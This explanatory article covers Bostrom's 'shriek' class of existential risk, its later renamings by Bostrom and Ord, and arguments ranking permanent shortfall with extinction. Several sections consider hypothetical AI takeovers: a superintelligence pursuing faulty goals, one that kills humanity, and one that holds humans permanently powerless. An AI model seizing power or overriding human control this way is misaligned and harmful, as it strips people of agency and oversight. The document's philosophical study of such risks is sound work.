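# Shrieks: Permanent Loss of Humanity's Potential Without Extinction

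## What a shriek is in Bostrom's 2002 classification

A shriek is an outcome in which an advanced civilization comes into being but realizes only a very small part of what was possible and desirable, and the loss is permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for one of four kinds of existential disaster, alongside bangs, crunches and whimpers. A shriek differs from extinction, the most familiar kind of existential disaster, in that somebody survives, possibly in great numbers and some comfort. Bostrom's later term "flawed realization" (2013) and Toby Ord's "unrecoverable dystopia" (2020) describe many of the same outcomes. Existential risk is still the starting point even for work that argues against giving it sole priority, such as *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

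Bostrom's first example concerns an upload, a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer, which then does the computations the neurons used to do. A successful transfer keeps the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It also makes the mind much easier to improve, since an engineer can run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its architecture. Past a certain point the upload may become clever enough to work out its own improvements, with each version better than the last at designing the next. If this runaway process is sudden, one mind ends up far beyond human intelligence while everybody else is roughly where they were. It can invent new technologies very quickly, and it probably gains power over other people. It may well be able to stop anyone else from uploading if it wants to.

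This scenario doesn't require anyone to die. Bostrom leaves the fate of everyone else open, and the upload could simply leave them alone. He counts the outcome as a disaster because the world that follows may reflect the preferences of one egoistical mind, and such a world may well contain only a tiny part of the good that could have existed. In the worst case, he adds, those preferences would be worse than worthless. The outcome is bad in comparison with the futures that the takeover ruled out.

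### Why an outcome with survivors can be "terminal"

Bostrom sorts risks by scope, which is the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, which is how badly each member of the group would fare. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. Local risks include a recession in one country, which is endurable, and genocide, which is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom classifies risks that are both global and terminal as existential.

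Bostrom adds probability as a further dimension of risk, meaning the best estimate people can make at the time. The first atomic bomb test therefore posed an existential risk, because some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though that was physically impossible.

The most important word in the grid is "terminal". Bostrom applies it to disasters that annihilate their victims or leave them "irreversibly crippled in ways that radically reduce their potential" to live as they aspire to. His examples for individuals are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. His examples for whole peoples are genocide and permanent enslavement. Someone who begins a life sentence at thirty may live another fifty years, some of them tolerable, but has lost nearly every life they might otherwise have led. A shriek is the same kind of loss for humankind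 as a whole, including its successors.

Bostrom defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanence therefore matters more to the classification than horror does. He counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover, though he allows that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. He treats a worldwide "dark age" the same way, provided that it passes, and there he refers the reader forward to his discussion of shrieks. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential either, though it would be terrible for the cities involved.

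The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is the wrong word for a disaster that humanity survives, but she keeps the term for continuity. She argues that a definition limited to extinction would leave out outcomes that worry analysts of these risks at least as much, such as an oppressive regime using advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. She also points out that some people doubt that extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, as certain views in population ethics (the study of how to value the creation of new lives) suggest. These people are still likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

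### The four classes

Bostrom defines three of his four classes by reference to posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings that we might one day be able to become, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours and much longer lives. The "post" does not imply that humans have died out. Bostrom treats posthumanity as part of what humanity has to hope for, so he counts merely failing to reach it as a disaster.

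| Class | Does intelligent life survive? | Does it reach posthumanity? | Does the definition mention speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | No | Not specified | Yes: "relatively sudden" |
| Crunch | Yes; human life continues in some form | No, and it never will | No |
| Shriek | Yes | Yes, but only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | No |
| Whimper | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes: "gradually" |

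A bang is the obvious case, such as an engineered virus that kills everyone. In a crunch, people survive but never develop further, perhaps because civilization has collapsed and the easily accessible coal and oil needed to rebuild it are gone. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a tiny degree.

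As the last column shows, Bostrom's definition of a shriek doesn't specify a speed, so it is wrong to define shrieks as slow disasters, as people often do. Two of his four definitions do include a speed, and he uses it to classify cases. He files the destruction of a future human civilization by hostile aliens under whimpers because a civilization spread across so much space would take a long time to conquer. His leading example of a shriek, the upload, depends on a takeover so fast that nobody else can keep up. But a shriek could also come slowly, and a footnote in the same paper describes a view on which one may already be under way.

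The mistake likely comes from confusing shrieks with whimpers. Both can end with a posthuman civilization that realizes only a small part of its potential, and a large part of the difference is that a whimper gets there gradually. Summaries can omit this. LessWrong's community wiki entry *Existential risk*, for instance, describes whimpers as cases in which humanity endures but achieves only a fraction of its potential. Without the word "gradually", that description fits a shriek equally well.

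Bostrom's one-line definition of a shriek also doesn't say that the outcome is permanent, although he writes that a crunch thwarts humanity's development "permanently" and that a whimper proceeds "irrevocably". Read alone, the definition of a shriek would cover a posthuman society that began narrowly and broadened out a century later. The requirement of permanence comes from the definition of existential risk, of which shrieks are a subclass.

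Bostrom took the names from two places. One is the last line of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", which says the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper". The poem was published in stages and reached its final form in November 1925, according to the centenary essay *This is the way the world ends*. The other is the title of a 1995 book by the philosopher of physics John Earman, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*, which supplied all four words. Earman's book is about Einstein's general theory of relativity rather than the fate of humanity. Craig Callender (1998) explained in a review that it covers the stranger things the theory permits, such as time travel and singularities, where the description of spacetime breaks down.

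"Whimper" already had a technical meaning in the study of spacetime singularities. *A Primer on Spacetime Singularities II* (2026) connects it with a 1974 paper by Ellis and King, *Was the Big Bang a Whimper?*, about a boundary of spacetime where the usual scalar measures of curvature stay finite but other signs of a singularity appear. Bostrom's classes don't draw on this physics, and he doesn't explain why he calls a stunted posthuman future a "shriek".

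### Potential and lock-in

A shriek permanently destroys potential, which is the value that humanity and its successors could still bring about. Bostrom uses the word in 2002 without formally defining it. Greaves suggests, while admitting that her argument is not watertight, that a loss of potential is best read as a loss of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

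Lock-in is entry into a state, or onto a path towards a state, that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, explains why "unlikely" is a better word here than "unable": the people in power might be able to change their society but never do it. A definition that required leaving to be physically impossible would exclude such rulers, who are among the central cases.

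The essay prefers a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing. Forethought's example is a contest between the United States and China for global dominance after the invention of superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human. The winner's system of government might later change a great deal, but the result of the contest could still affect how good the distant future was likely to be. Similarly, a civilization permanently impoverished by a shriek could have politics, fashions and even revolutions, so long as none of them ever took it out of the narrow range.

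### The other two scenarios, and how likely Bostrom thought them

Which futures count as shrieks depends on what is desirable. Bostrom leaves that question open, which is why LessWrong's entry calls the category "mainly undefined." Bostrom claims only that some scenarios would qualify under most reasonable interpretations. He names three, starting with the upload, and adds a catch-all for unforeseen ones.

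The second is flawed superintelligence, which Bostrom describes in a single sentence. Its builders program it badly, it takes over, and it carries out the faulty goals they gave it by mistake. He explains this kind of mistake in his discussion of bangs. The builders might make a subgoal into a final goal, so that a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. This wipes out humankind, so Bostrom classes it as a bang. The same programming error could lead to a bang or a shriek, depending on what the machine does next.

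A machine takeover is a shriek only if some form of posthumanity exists afterwards. Another of Bostrom's footnotes implies that a sufficiently capable superintelligence can itself count as posthuman, which is slightly at odds with his account of posthumans as beings that we might become.

Bostrom's third example is a repressive global regime. He imagines an intolerant world government, perhaps acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that is stable and decides to realize only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. This government could allow much more but chooses not to, which is the situation that a definition of lock-in should capture, according to the Forethought essay.

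Bostrom describes a similar government among his crunches. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, protects itself against revolt with advanced surveillance or mind control, and halts progress before anybody becomes posthuman. His literary example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The shriek regime differs in that it lets the technology arrive and then forbids most of its uses.

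Bostrom also describes a shorter route to the same outcome, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. If the machine arises suddenly and is powerful enough to take over the world, the posthuman future may express only the peculiar values of its owners or designers. Whether this is a shriek depends on what those values are, so concentrated power alone is not enough. In an appendix, he even suggests that a single decision-maker at the top, which might be a democratic world government, may be the only protection against one of his whimpers. The danger in his shrieks comes from combining such power with narrow or mistaken aims, and the technology works well enough for those aims to spread everywhere and last.

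Bostrom writes that the shriek scenarios "appear to have substantial probability" and that strategic planning should take them seriously. He gives no figure and, beyond describing the scenarios, no argument that their probability is substantial. He says that the examples within each class are listed roughly in order of likelihood, which would make the upload scenario the most probable of the three. In that scenario, he assumes without argument that uploads arrive before human-level artificial intelligence.

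Bostrom's simulation argument bears indirectly on the probability of a shriek. Free, wealthy posthumans with human-like motives might well run many computer simulations of their ancestors, in which case most minds like ours would be simulated. Anyone who believes we are not in a simulation therefore has some reason to expect few such posthumans, and Bostrom takes the argument to lower the probability of a world full of them. A world without them could be a shriek, but it could also be a good world whose inhabitants have no interest in simulating anyone. Bostrom does not connect the argument to shrieks himself.

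Bostrom's subjective opinion in the paper is that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This figure covers all four classes together. He remarks that crunches seem much less likely than bangs, but he does not say how much of the total probability comes from shrieks.

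## Later names for the same outcome, and cases that are hard to classify

About a decade after his first paper, Bostrom gave up all four of its names. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential risks by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, and in what condition. Technological maturity is a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. The new classes are:

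- human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches it
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed"
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects, but later events ruin those prospects for good

Bostrom later called most of the outcomes he had named shrieks "flawed realizations." He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, which matters when classifying outcomes that involve machines.

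Permanent stagnation takes three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, civilization loses much of its technology and never gets it back. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above where it is today but far below technological maturity. In a recurrent collapse, civilization keeps collapsing and recovering but never reaches technological maturity.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

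Technological maturity is defined by what a civilization can do, rather than by what kind of beings exist, as posthumanity was. A civilization is mature if it could quickly develop and deploy the relevant technologies whenever it chose, even if it has not deployed all of them. Bostrom's examples include self-replicating probes that colonize space, deep changes to human biology, and computers that can run emulated brains or superintelligent minds.

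This change moves some outcomes into a different class. Suppose people come to live for a thousand years and think far better than we do, but their technology then stops improving well below the feasible level. They are posthuman in the 2002 sense, so their world is a shriek if they have missed most of what was desirable, but under the 2013 definitions it is a case of plateauing.

Suppose that ordinary humans acquire mature technology and permanently refuse to alter themselves. Under Bostrom's 2002 classification, this would be a crunch, because posthumanity never arrives. Under his 2013 classification, it is a flawed realization if the refusal deprives them of most of the value they could have attained, and otherwise it may not be a catastrophe. Bostrom says only that permanently ruling out such changes to human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", which is more cautious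 than his earlier position.

### What "dismally" and "irremediably" mean

In Bostrom's sense, a realization is dismally flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that could otherwise have come about, and irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards. "Dismal" here is a comparison with what was attainable and doesn't imply misery, so a pleasant civilization can be dismally flawed.

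The comparison covers the whole future. A newly mature civilization would start with one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings, and it would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually command. Bostrom judges it by whether it is on track to obtain most of those resources and use them well, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief". The quality of the start therefore doesn't determine whether a realization is flawed.

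As with shrieks, calling an outcome dismal involves a value judgment. Bostrom describes extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive classes, and flawed realization and subsequent ruination as normative ones. He offers one case that he expects most people to agree on, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. Other cases depend on contested values. For example, a mature civilization that never helps suffering wild animals could count as a flawed realization if helping them is important enough.

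### Unconsummated and ephemeral realization

Flawed realization has two forms. The closer match to a shriek is unconsummated realization, in which humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. In Bostrom's main example, machines replace biological minds but, because of how they are designed, are not conscious. Their civilization might be extremely wealthy and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. In his milder versions, there might be some conscious minds but far fewer than the same resources could support, or a great many that are much less happy than they could have been. There might also be vast numbers of very happy minds in a future that still lacks some other crucial ingredient of value.

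In an ephemeral realization, civilization at first puts its mature technology to good use, but the way it reached maturity makes decline unavoidable. Bostrom's example is a humanity so divided at the start that it splinters into competing factions. Reuniting them may be impossible, and the approach to maturity may have been the last good chance to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The factions might then waste their potential on wars or on preparing for them. Economic and evolutionary competition among machine intelligences might favour undesirable traits, or rival colonizers might use up the resources of space trying to get ahead of one another.

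In 2002 Bostrom classed both the evolutionary erosion of values and the wasteful colonization race as whimpers. Even then he thought that near-term choices might make these outcomes inevitable. The 2013 classes develop this idea by treating a realization as flawed from the beginning if the cause of the decay is already present at maturity, however long the decay takes.

Subsequent ruination covers civilizations that started out sound but were later ruined. Bostrom suspects the main danger to them would come from outside, either from hostile aliens or, if our world is a simulation, from whoever runs it. If the decline was bound to happen, the case is ephemeral realization instead, but even a historian who had watched the whole decline might find that hard to judge.

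### Ord's three classes and three kinds of dystopia

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value".

Ord doesn't define any of these classes by a level of technology, so unrecoverable dystopia is much broader than flawed realization. He thinks that even locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his comparison with parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the decision may already have locked in a terrible long-term outcome.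 A world frozen in its present state would still have humans and civilization, so the only one of Ord's classes it could fit is unrecoverable dystopia.

Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most want a desired one.

The enforced kind is the most familiar from fiction, and the EA Forum's wiki entry on dystopia gives George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an example. For the undesired kind, the entry borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none can safely be the first to stop. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, attributes a more realistic example to Ord, in which competition for the lowest costs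 leaves most of the world in bleak conditions on extremely low wages.

Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion and a world that never recognizes some serious injustice. In a third example, people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realizing how much less valuable the machines are. This third example closely resembles Bostrom's example of an unconsummated realization.

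These three kinds of dystopia differ in why people stay in them, but they may be equally bad. The distinction is useful because Bostrom's classes leave it out. The repressive world government he describes could be an enforced dystopia, or a desired one if most of its subjects shared its mistaken convictions.

### How the classes correspond

Bostrom doesn't translate his old classes into his new ones. Applying the definitions gives roughly these results:

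| Outcome | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden disaster ends all intelligent life on Earth before technological maturity | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Progress stops before anyone becomes posthuman | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Unrecoverable dystopia |
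| Posthumans stop far short of mature technology and miss most of what was desirable | Shriek | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Posthumans have mature technology but realize little of what was desirable | Shriek | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Competition gradually erodes what we value | Whimper | Flawed realization (ephemeral) | Unrecoverable dystopia, or extinction if nobody who counts as human remains |
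| Hostile aliens slowly conquer a flourishing civilization | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Extinction, or unrecoverable dystopia if some people survive |

"Unrecoverable dystopia" is a poor synonym for "shriek" because it also covers some crunches and some whimpers. "Flawed realization" is closer, but it leaves out posthumans who plateau and includes futures that start well but are bound to go wrong. Recurrent collapse has no obvious place in Ord's scheme, because civilization is neither permanently lost nor intact.

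### World governments before and after posthumanity

The 2002 paper describes two repressive world governments, one a crunch and the other a shriek, and the 2013 scheme also puts them in separate classes. The one that halts technology early becomes a case of plateauing. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain might make such a government impossible to overthrow. The one that rules over posthumans produces an unconsummated realization, provided that its technology is mature. A government that takes over after humanity becomes posthuman but well before technology matures is a shriek in the 2002 scheme and a case of plateauing in the 2013 one.

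The 2013 line between stagnation and flawed realization is also less clear than it looks, because a civilization can be mature without using its technology. Suppose a regime bans space colonization and brain emulation, but its machines could develop both within a few years. The civilization is already mature, so the outcome is a flawed realization. If the same ban came a century earlier, when the technology was still far out of reach, the outcome would be stagnation.

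Ord's scheme avoids this problem by treating both governments as unrecoverable dystopias, but it doesn't record how far technology had advanced. The difference may not matter much to the people living under either government.

### An AI that replaces humans

Suppose an AI kills every human and then builds a large civilization with nothing of value in it. In 2002 Bostrom classified the annihilation of humankind by a superintelligence as a bang. But a bang by definition ends Earth-originating intelligent life, and this AI is intelligent and comes from Earth. If it is capable enough to count as a form of posthumanity, the outcome fits the definition of a shriek better.

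The 2013 scheme classifies this outcome more clearly, as an unconsummated realization. Bostrom takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, and he says that a sufficiently powerful machine civilization would count as technologically mature. The odd result is that an event can kill every human being without counting as "human extinction".

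Ord's class of extinction, a world without humans, seems to fit better. But Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we create, a complication that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. An AI that kills everyone and then builds something worthless doesn't look like such a being, so the outcome is still extinction. Yet if people had willingly handed the world over to unfeeling machines, Ord would call it a desired dystopia, even if the resulting world looked exactly the same.

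Convergence Analysis also finds Bostrom's wording too broad, for a different reason. If humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, it would be Earth-originating too, although its future would hardly be ours. Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants", which excludes the unrelated species but leaves open whether an AI that killed its makers is one of their descendants.

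### An AI that keeps humans alive but powerless

Bostrom considers a very similar case in note 11 of the 2002 paper, where a badly programmed superintelligence decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this could be a "whimper". He writes that the machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, and that otherwise the outcome would be a shriek.

"Whimper" here is almost certainly a slip for "crunch". The note is attached to the list of crunches, and its condition makes sense only for a crunch, in which posthumanity never arrives, since a whimper begins with a posthuman civilization. With that correction, the outcome is a crunch if the machine is limited and a shriek if it is very capable. A machine that can restrain all of humanity indefinitely is unlikely to be very limited, so there is good reason to doubt that the case could be a crunch.

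In the 2013 scheme, a powerful machine of this kind brings about a flawed realization if its civilization contains little of value. If the machine created enormous value for itself or for other minds, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe, even if humans had little say in it. For Ord, a world with little value in which humans survive without power is an unrecoverable dystopia, but the kind of dystopia depends on whose wishes count. It is enforced if the AI counts as one of those who want it, and undesired if only the unhappy humans count. If the AI kept the humans content, it would be a desired dystopia.

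*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful human agency as separate features of an outcome, so such cases can be described without forcing them into one class. Here humans survive and civilization may be very capable, but human agency is gone. Bostrom's two schemes and Ord's do not record the loss of agency separately. The paper warns that such a description cannot show whether a loss is permanent, because the same loss might be reversible in some situations but not others.

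### Slow extinction through falling fertility

A population can shrink towards nothing without any disaster. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a hundred women need to have slightly more than 205 children to replace their generation. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) calculates what would happen if the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the United States rate in 2020. Each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the last. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, and fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

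Geruso and Spears present this as an illustration of a trend and don't expect the arithmetic to hold down to the last couple. They worry that a population of a few million, or a few hundred million, might not survive a disaster that a larger one could. They cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. In *Depopulation and longtermism*, a later summary of the work, Geruso writes that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide choose to have too few children to replace themselves.

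The title *With a Whimper* uses "whimper" in its everyday sense. Nobody in this scenario has become posthuman, which rules out a whimper in Bostrom's sense and a shriek. If humanity dies out completely, it isn't a crunch either. It also isn't a bang, because a bang is relatively sudden and results from an accident or a deliberate act of destruction. If an ordinary epidemic killed the last few million people, that event might look like a bang, but the long decline would have caused most of the damage.

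In 2002, Bostrom mentioned a "gradual loss of human fertility" among the hazards he left off his list of bangs, because he thought it too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster. He didn't mention that its slowness conflicts with his definition of a bang, so he seems to have thought of it as an improbable bang.

The case is easy to classify under both later schemes. Bostrom's 2013 term for it is human extinction, provided that it happens before technological maturity, and Ord's is extinction. If a small population survives but never rebuilds an advanced civilization, Bostrom's term is unrecovered collapse and Ord's is unrecoverable collapse.

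### Choosing between the schemes, and the fate of the word

The 2013 scheme has no gap of this kind, because humanity either reaches technological maturity or doesn't, and if it does, its prospects are either flawed from the start, ruined later or realized. But the scheme leaves out how quickly the loss happens, which the 2002 definitions of bangs and whimpers include. Using the 2013 classes also requires judging what a civilization near the limits of technology could have achieved, which is hard because no one has seen one.

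Ord's classes are easier to apply, because it is usually clear whether humans and civilization still exist. But the word "dystopia" can mislead, because it suggests cruelty or squalor. The EA Forum entry notes that classical utilitarianism could count a world as a dystopia even if everyone in it lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. The older term "shriek" at least has no everyday meaning that would lead readers to expect visible suffering.

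Scholars seem to have largely stopped using the word "shriek". It now appears mainly in accounts of the 2002 paper, such as LessWrong's wiki entry on existential risk. No single vocabulary has replaced it, and Greaves notes that even "existential catastrophe" has no uniform meaning. The journal review *Extinction of the human species* mentions "irrecoverable collapse" and "more esoteric dystopian scenarios" but sets both aside to focus on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) acknowledges Ord's broader classes but proposes that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of human extinction, since most current discussion is about that. If this usage became standard, most shrieks would no longer count as existential risks.

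## The view that a permanent shortfall ranks with extinction

Bostrom and Ord don't restrict "existential risk" to extinction because they think survival in some conditions would not be far better than dying out. In their view, most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future, and a civilization permanently stuck in a poor state has lost most of that future too. Bostrom describes the catastrophes that humanity survives as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. The comparison is rough, so some of them could be less bad than extinction and others worse.

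### From Parfit's wars to survival in a poor state

The argument starts from the end of *Reasons and Persons*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He wrote that most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

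His reason was the length of time at stake. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a day, civilization so far would fill a fraction of a second. Only the smaller war would leave survivors to continue that history.

Bostrom similarly argues that an existential catastrophe would be much worse than the worst events of the past century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust hardly show up on a graph of world population. An existential catastrophe might cause a steep drop on the same graph, but most of its badness would lie in the centuries the graph doesn't cover.

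Parfit's conclusion about extinction depends on what happens after the smaller war. If the survivors never rebuild, and their descendants spend the next billion years hungry and illiterate, the smaller war is nearly as bad as the larger one, and the greater difference is between peace and the smaller war. A stable world government that kept everyone in a similarly poor condition for a billion years would cause about the same loss, even if nobody died when it took power.

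Ord treats extinction as one kind of lock-in. He excludes "new dark ages" from his subject, though they would be terrible, because he is concerned only with permanent losses.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, which extinction would reduce. The other group sees little value in the mere sum and cares about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. This group thinks extinction would be so bad because the highest achievements are still to come.

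Both groups can extend their reasoning to futures with survivors, but they would disagree about which of those futures are nearly as bad as extinction. A government that kept a vast population happy while suppressing science and art might satisfy a classical utilitarian, but someone who cares about ideal goods would consider it nearly as bad as extinction.

### The size of the loss

Bostrom's most cautious estimate covers only biological humans on Earth. He supposes that a billion people, about an eighth of the present population, could live here sustainably for a billion years. This gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of roughly a hundred years each.

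His other estimates include the rest of the reachable universe:

| Who lives, and where | Years of life | Lives of about 100 years | 1 per cent of those lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10^18 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10^34 | 10^32 | 10^30 |
| Minds emulated on computers powered by stars | 10^54 | 10^52 | 10^50 |

For the second estimate, Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years. Each of these planets adds 10^18 years of life, so the total implies about 10^16 of them and 10^19 stars.

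The third estimate assumes that one star can power 10^42 computer operations per second and that emulating a human brain takes 10^17. One star could therefore run 10^25 minds at once. Over 5 billion years, that is 5 × 10^34 years of life per star, or roughly 10^54 for 10^19 stars. Bostrom also expresses this total as 10^71 operations, which appears to be a slip, because it leaves out the number of seconds in a year. The correct figure is about 10^78, but the estimate of life-years is unaffected.

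Bostrom concedes that several of the inputs are debatable, but the comparison between extinction and a shortfall doesn't depend on them. On the smallest estimate, extinction would lose the value of 10^16 good lives. If humanity survived but only ever realized 1 per cent of that value, it would lose the equivalent of 9.9 × 10^15 lives, or 99 per cent as much. The proportion is the same for the larger estimates.

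A future of this kind needn't look like a disaster. The remaining value could consist of 10^14 good lives, more than 800 times the roughly 120 billion people born so far, and the people living them might think history had gone rather well. The same value could also be spread over 10^16 lives, each only a hundredth as good as it could have been.

A future in which humanity survives can also be worse than extinction. If its suffering outweighed its happiness by the equivalent of 10^15 good lives, it would fall short of the best outcome by 10 per cent more than extinction would. Bostrom allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

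The 1 per cent example does assume that humanity would otherwise have realized its whole potential, which nobody can count on. Greaves discusses definitions that allow for this by using expected value, with extinction as the benchmark. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

Here V is value, X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

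The case for ranking a permanent shortfall with extinction is strongest for people who are fairly optimistic about humanity's future. Suppose we expected humanity to achieve a tenth of its potential. The expected loss from extinction would then be equivalent to 10^15 lives, and being held to 1 per cent of the potential would lose 90 per cent as much. If we expected humanity to achieve a fiftieth, being held to 1 per cent would lose half as much as extinction.

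Greaves also describes a global dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. If life under the dictatorship is worthless and overthrowing it would restore the future's full value, expected value falls to about 1 per cent of what it was, the same as if humanity were guaranteed a future worth 1 per cent as much. She counts the dictatorship's takeover as an existential catastrophe even though a good future is still possible.

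With so many lives at stake, tiny changes in probability matter a great deal. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. The same reduction in the chance of a permanent 99 per cent shortfall would be worth 99 million lives. Bostrom adds that this kind of reasoning has unresolved problems with infinite values and very small probabilities.

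### What the calculation assumes

Bostrom assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that the value of a life of a given length and quality doesn't depend on when someone lives it or on whether that person exists yet. He calls this the simplest case and says the assumptions could be relaxed.

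Each of these assumptions matters to the comparison with extinction. If extra lives added less and less value, 10^14 lives might be almost as good as 10^16, and the shortfall would be small. Discounting future lives would matter even more. If lives counted for 1 per cent less with each year that passed, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one 23,000th of a life today. Present people would then dominate the calculation, and because extinction kills them and a shriek may not, the two would no longer be similarly bad. The assumption about people who don't yet exist is the most disputed, and many objections from population ethics and from critics of the field begin by challenging it.

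Bostrom argues that other moral outlooks also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project, which includes building a better society and carrying on science and the arts. A shriek would drastically reduce the scope of that project. Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us.

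These outlooks give reasons to avoid a shriek, but it is less clear that they imply it would be about as bad as extinction. Adams puts great weight on continuity, and people living under a repressive regime could still raise children, remember their history and hand on some of their traditions, which would be impossible after extinction. The claim that a shriek is comparably serious therefore rests mainly on the two ways of thinking that Parfit identified: adding up happiness and caring about the highest achievements.

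### Delay and permanent loss

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, which for him means maximizing the probability that humanity eventually settles space. He concludes this even though each year of delay in developing advanced technology and settling space loses happy lives that people could have lived that year, and under some plausible assumptions the loss is extremely large. The waste in his title is this loss from delay, though other writers often use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would lose.

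Delay loses little by comparison because the future is so long. As the universe expands, more galaxies move permanently out of our reach each year, but Ord estimates the relative loss at only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of humanity's potential. If a precaution took a million years but reduced the chance of a permanent 99 per cent shortfall by a tenth of a percentage point, its expected benefit would be about five times the loss from the delay.

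A slow route to a good future is therefore not a shriek on this view. In 2002 Bostrom considered a possible exception. Many people very much want to live to see a posthuman world, and a desirable one might have to include as many of those now alive as possible. In that case, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a shriek, because the delay would be a permanent loss for those who died before it, unless some breakthrough kept people alive or they had themselves frozen. He left the question open.

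The same reasoning explains why Bostrom cares more about how efficiently a civilization uses its resources late in its history than about how much it produces soon after reaching technological maturity. For example, two civilizations might each have the same fixed resources for 10 billion years. One immediately achieves half of what is possible and never improves. The other achieves a tenth for the first ten million years and everything possible after that. The first ends up with 50 per cent of the possible value, and the second with 99.9 per cent.

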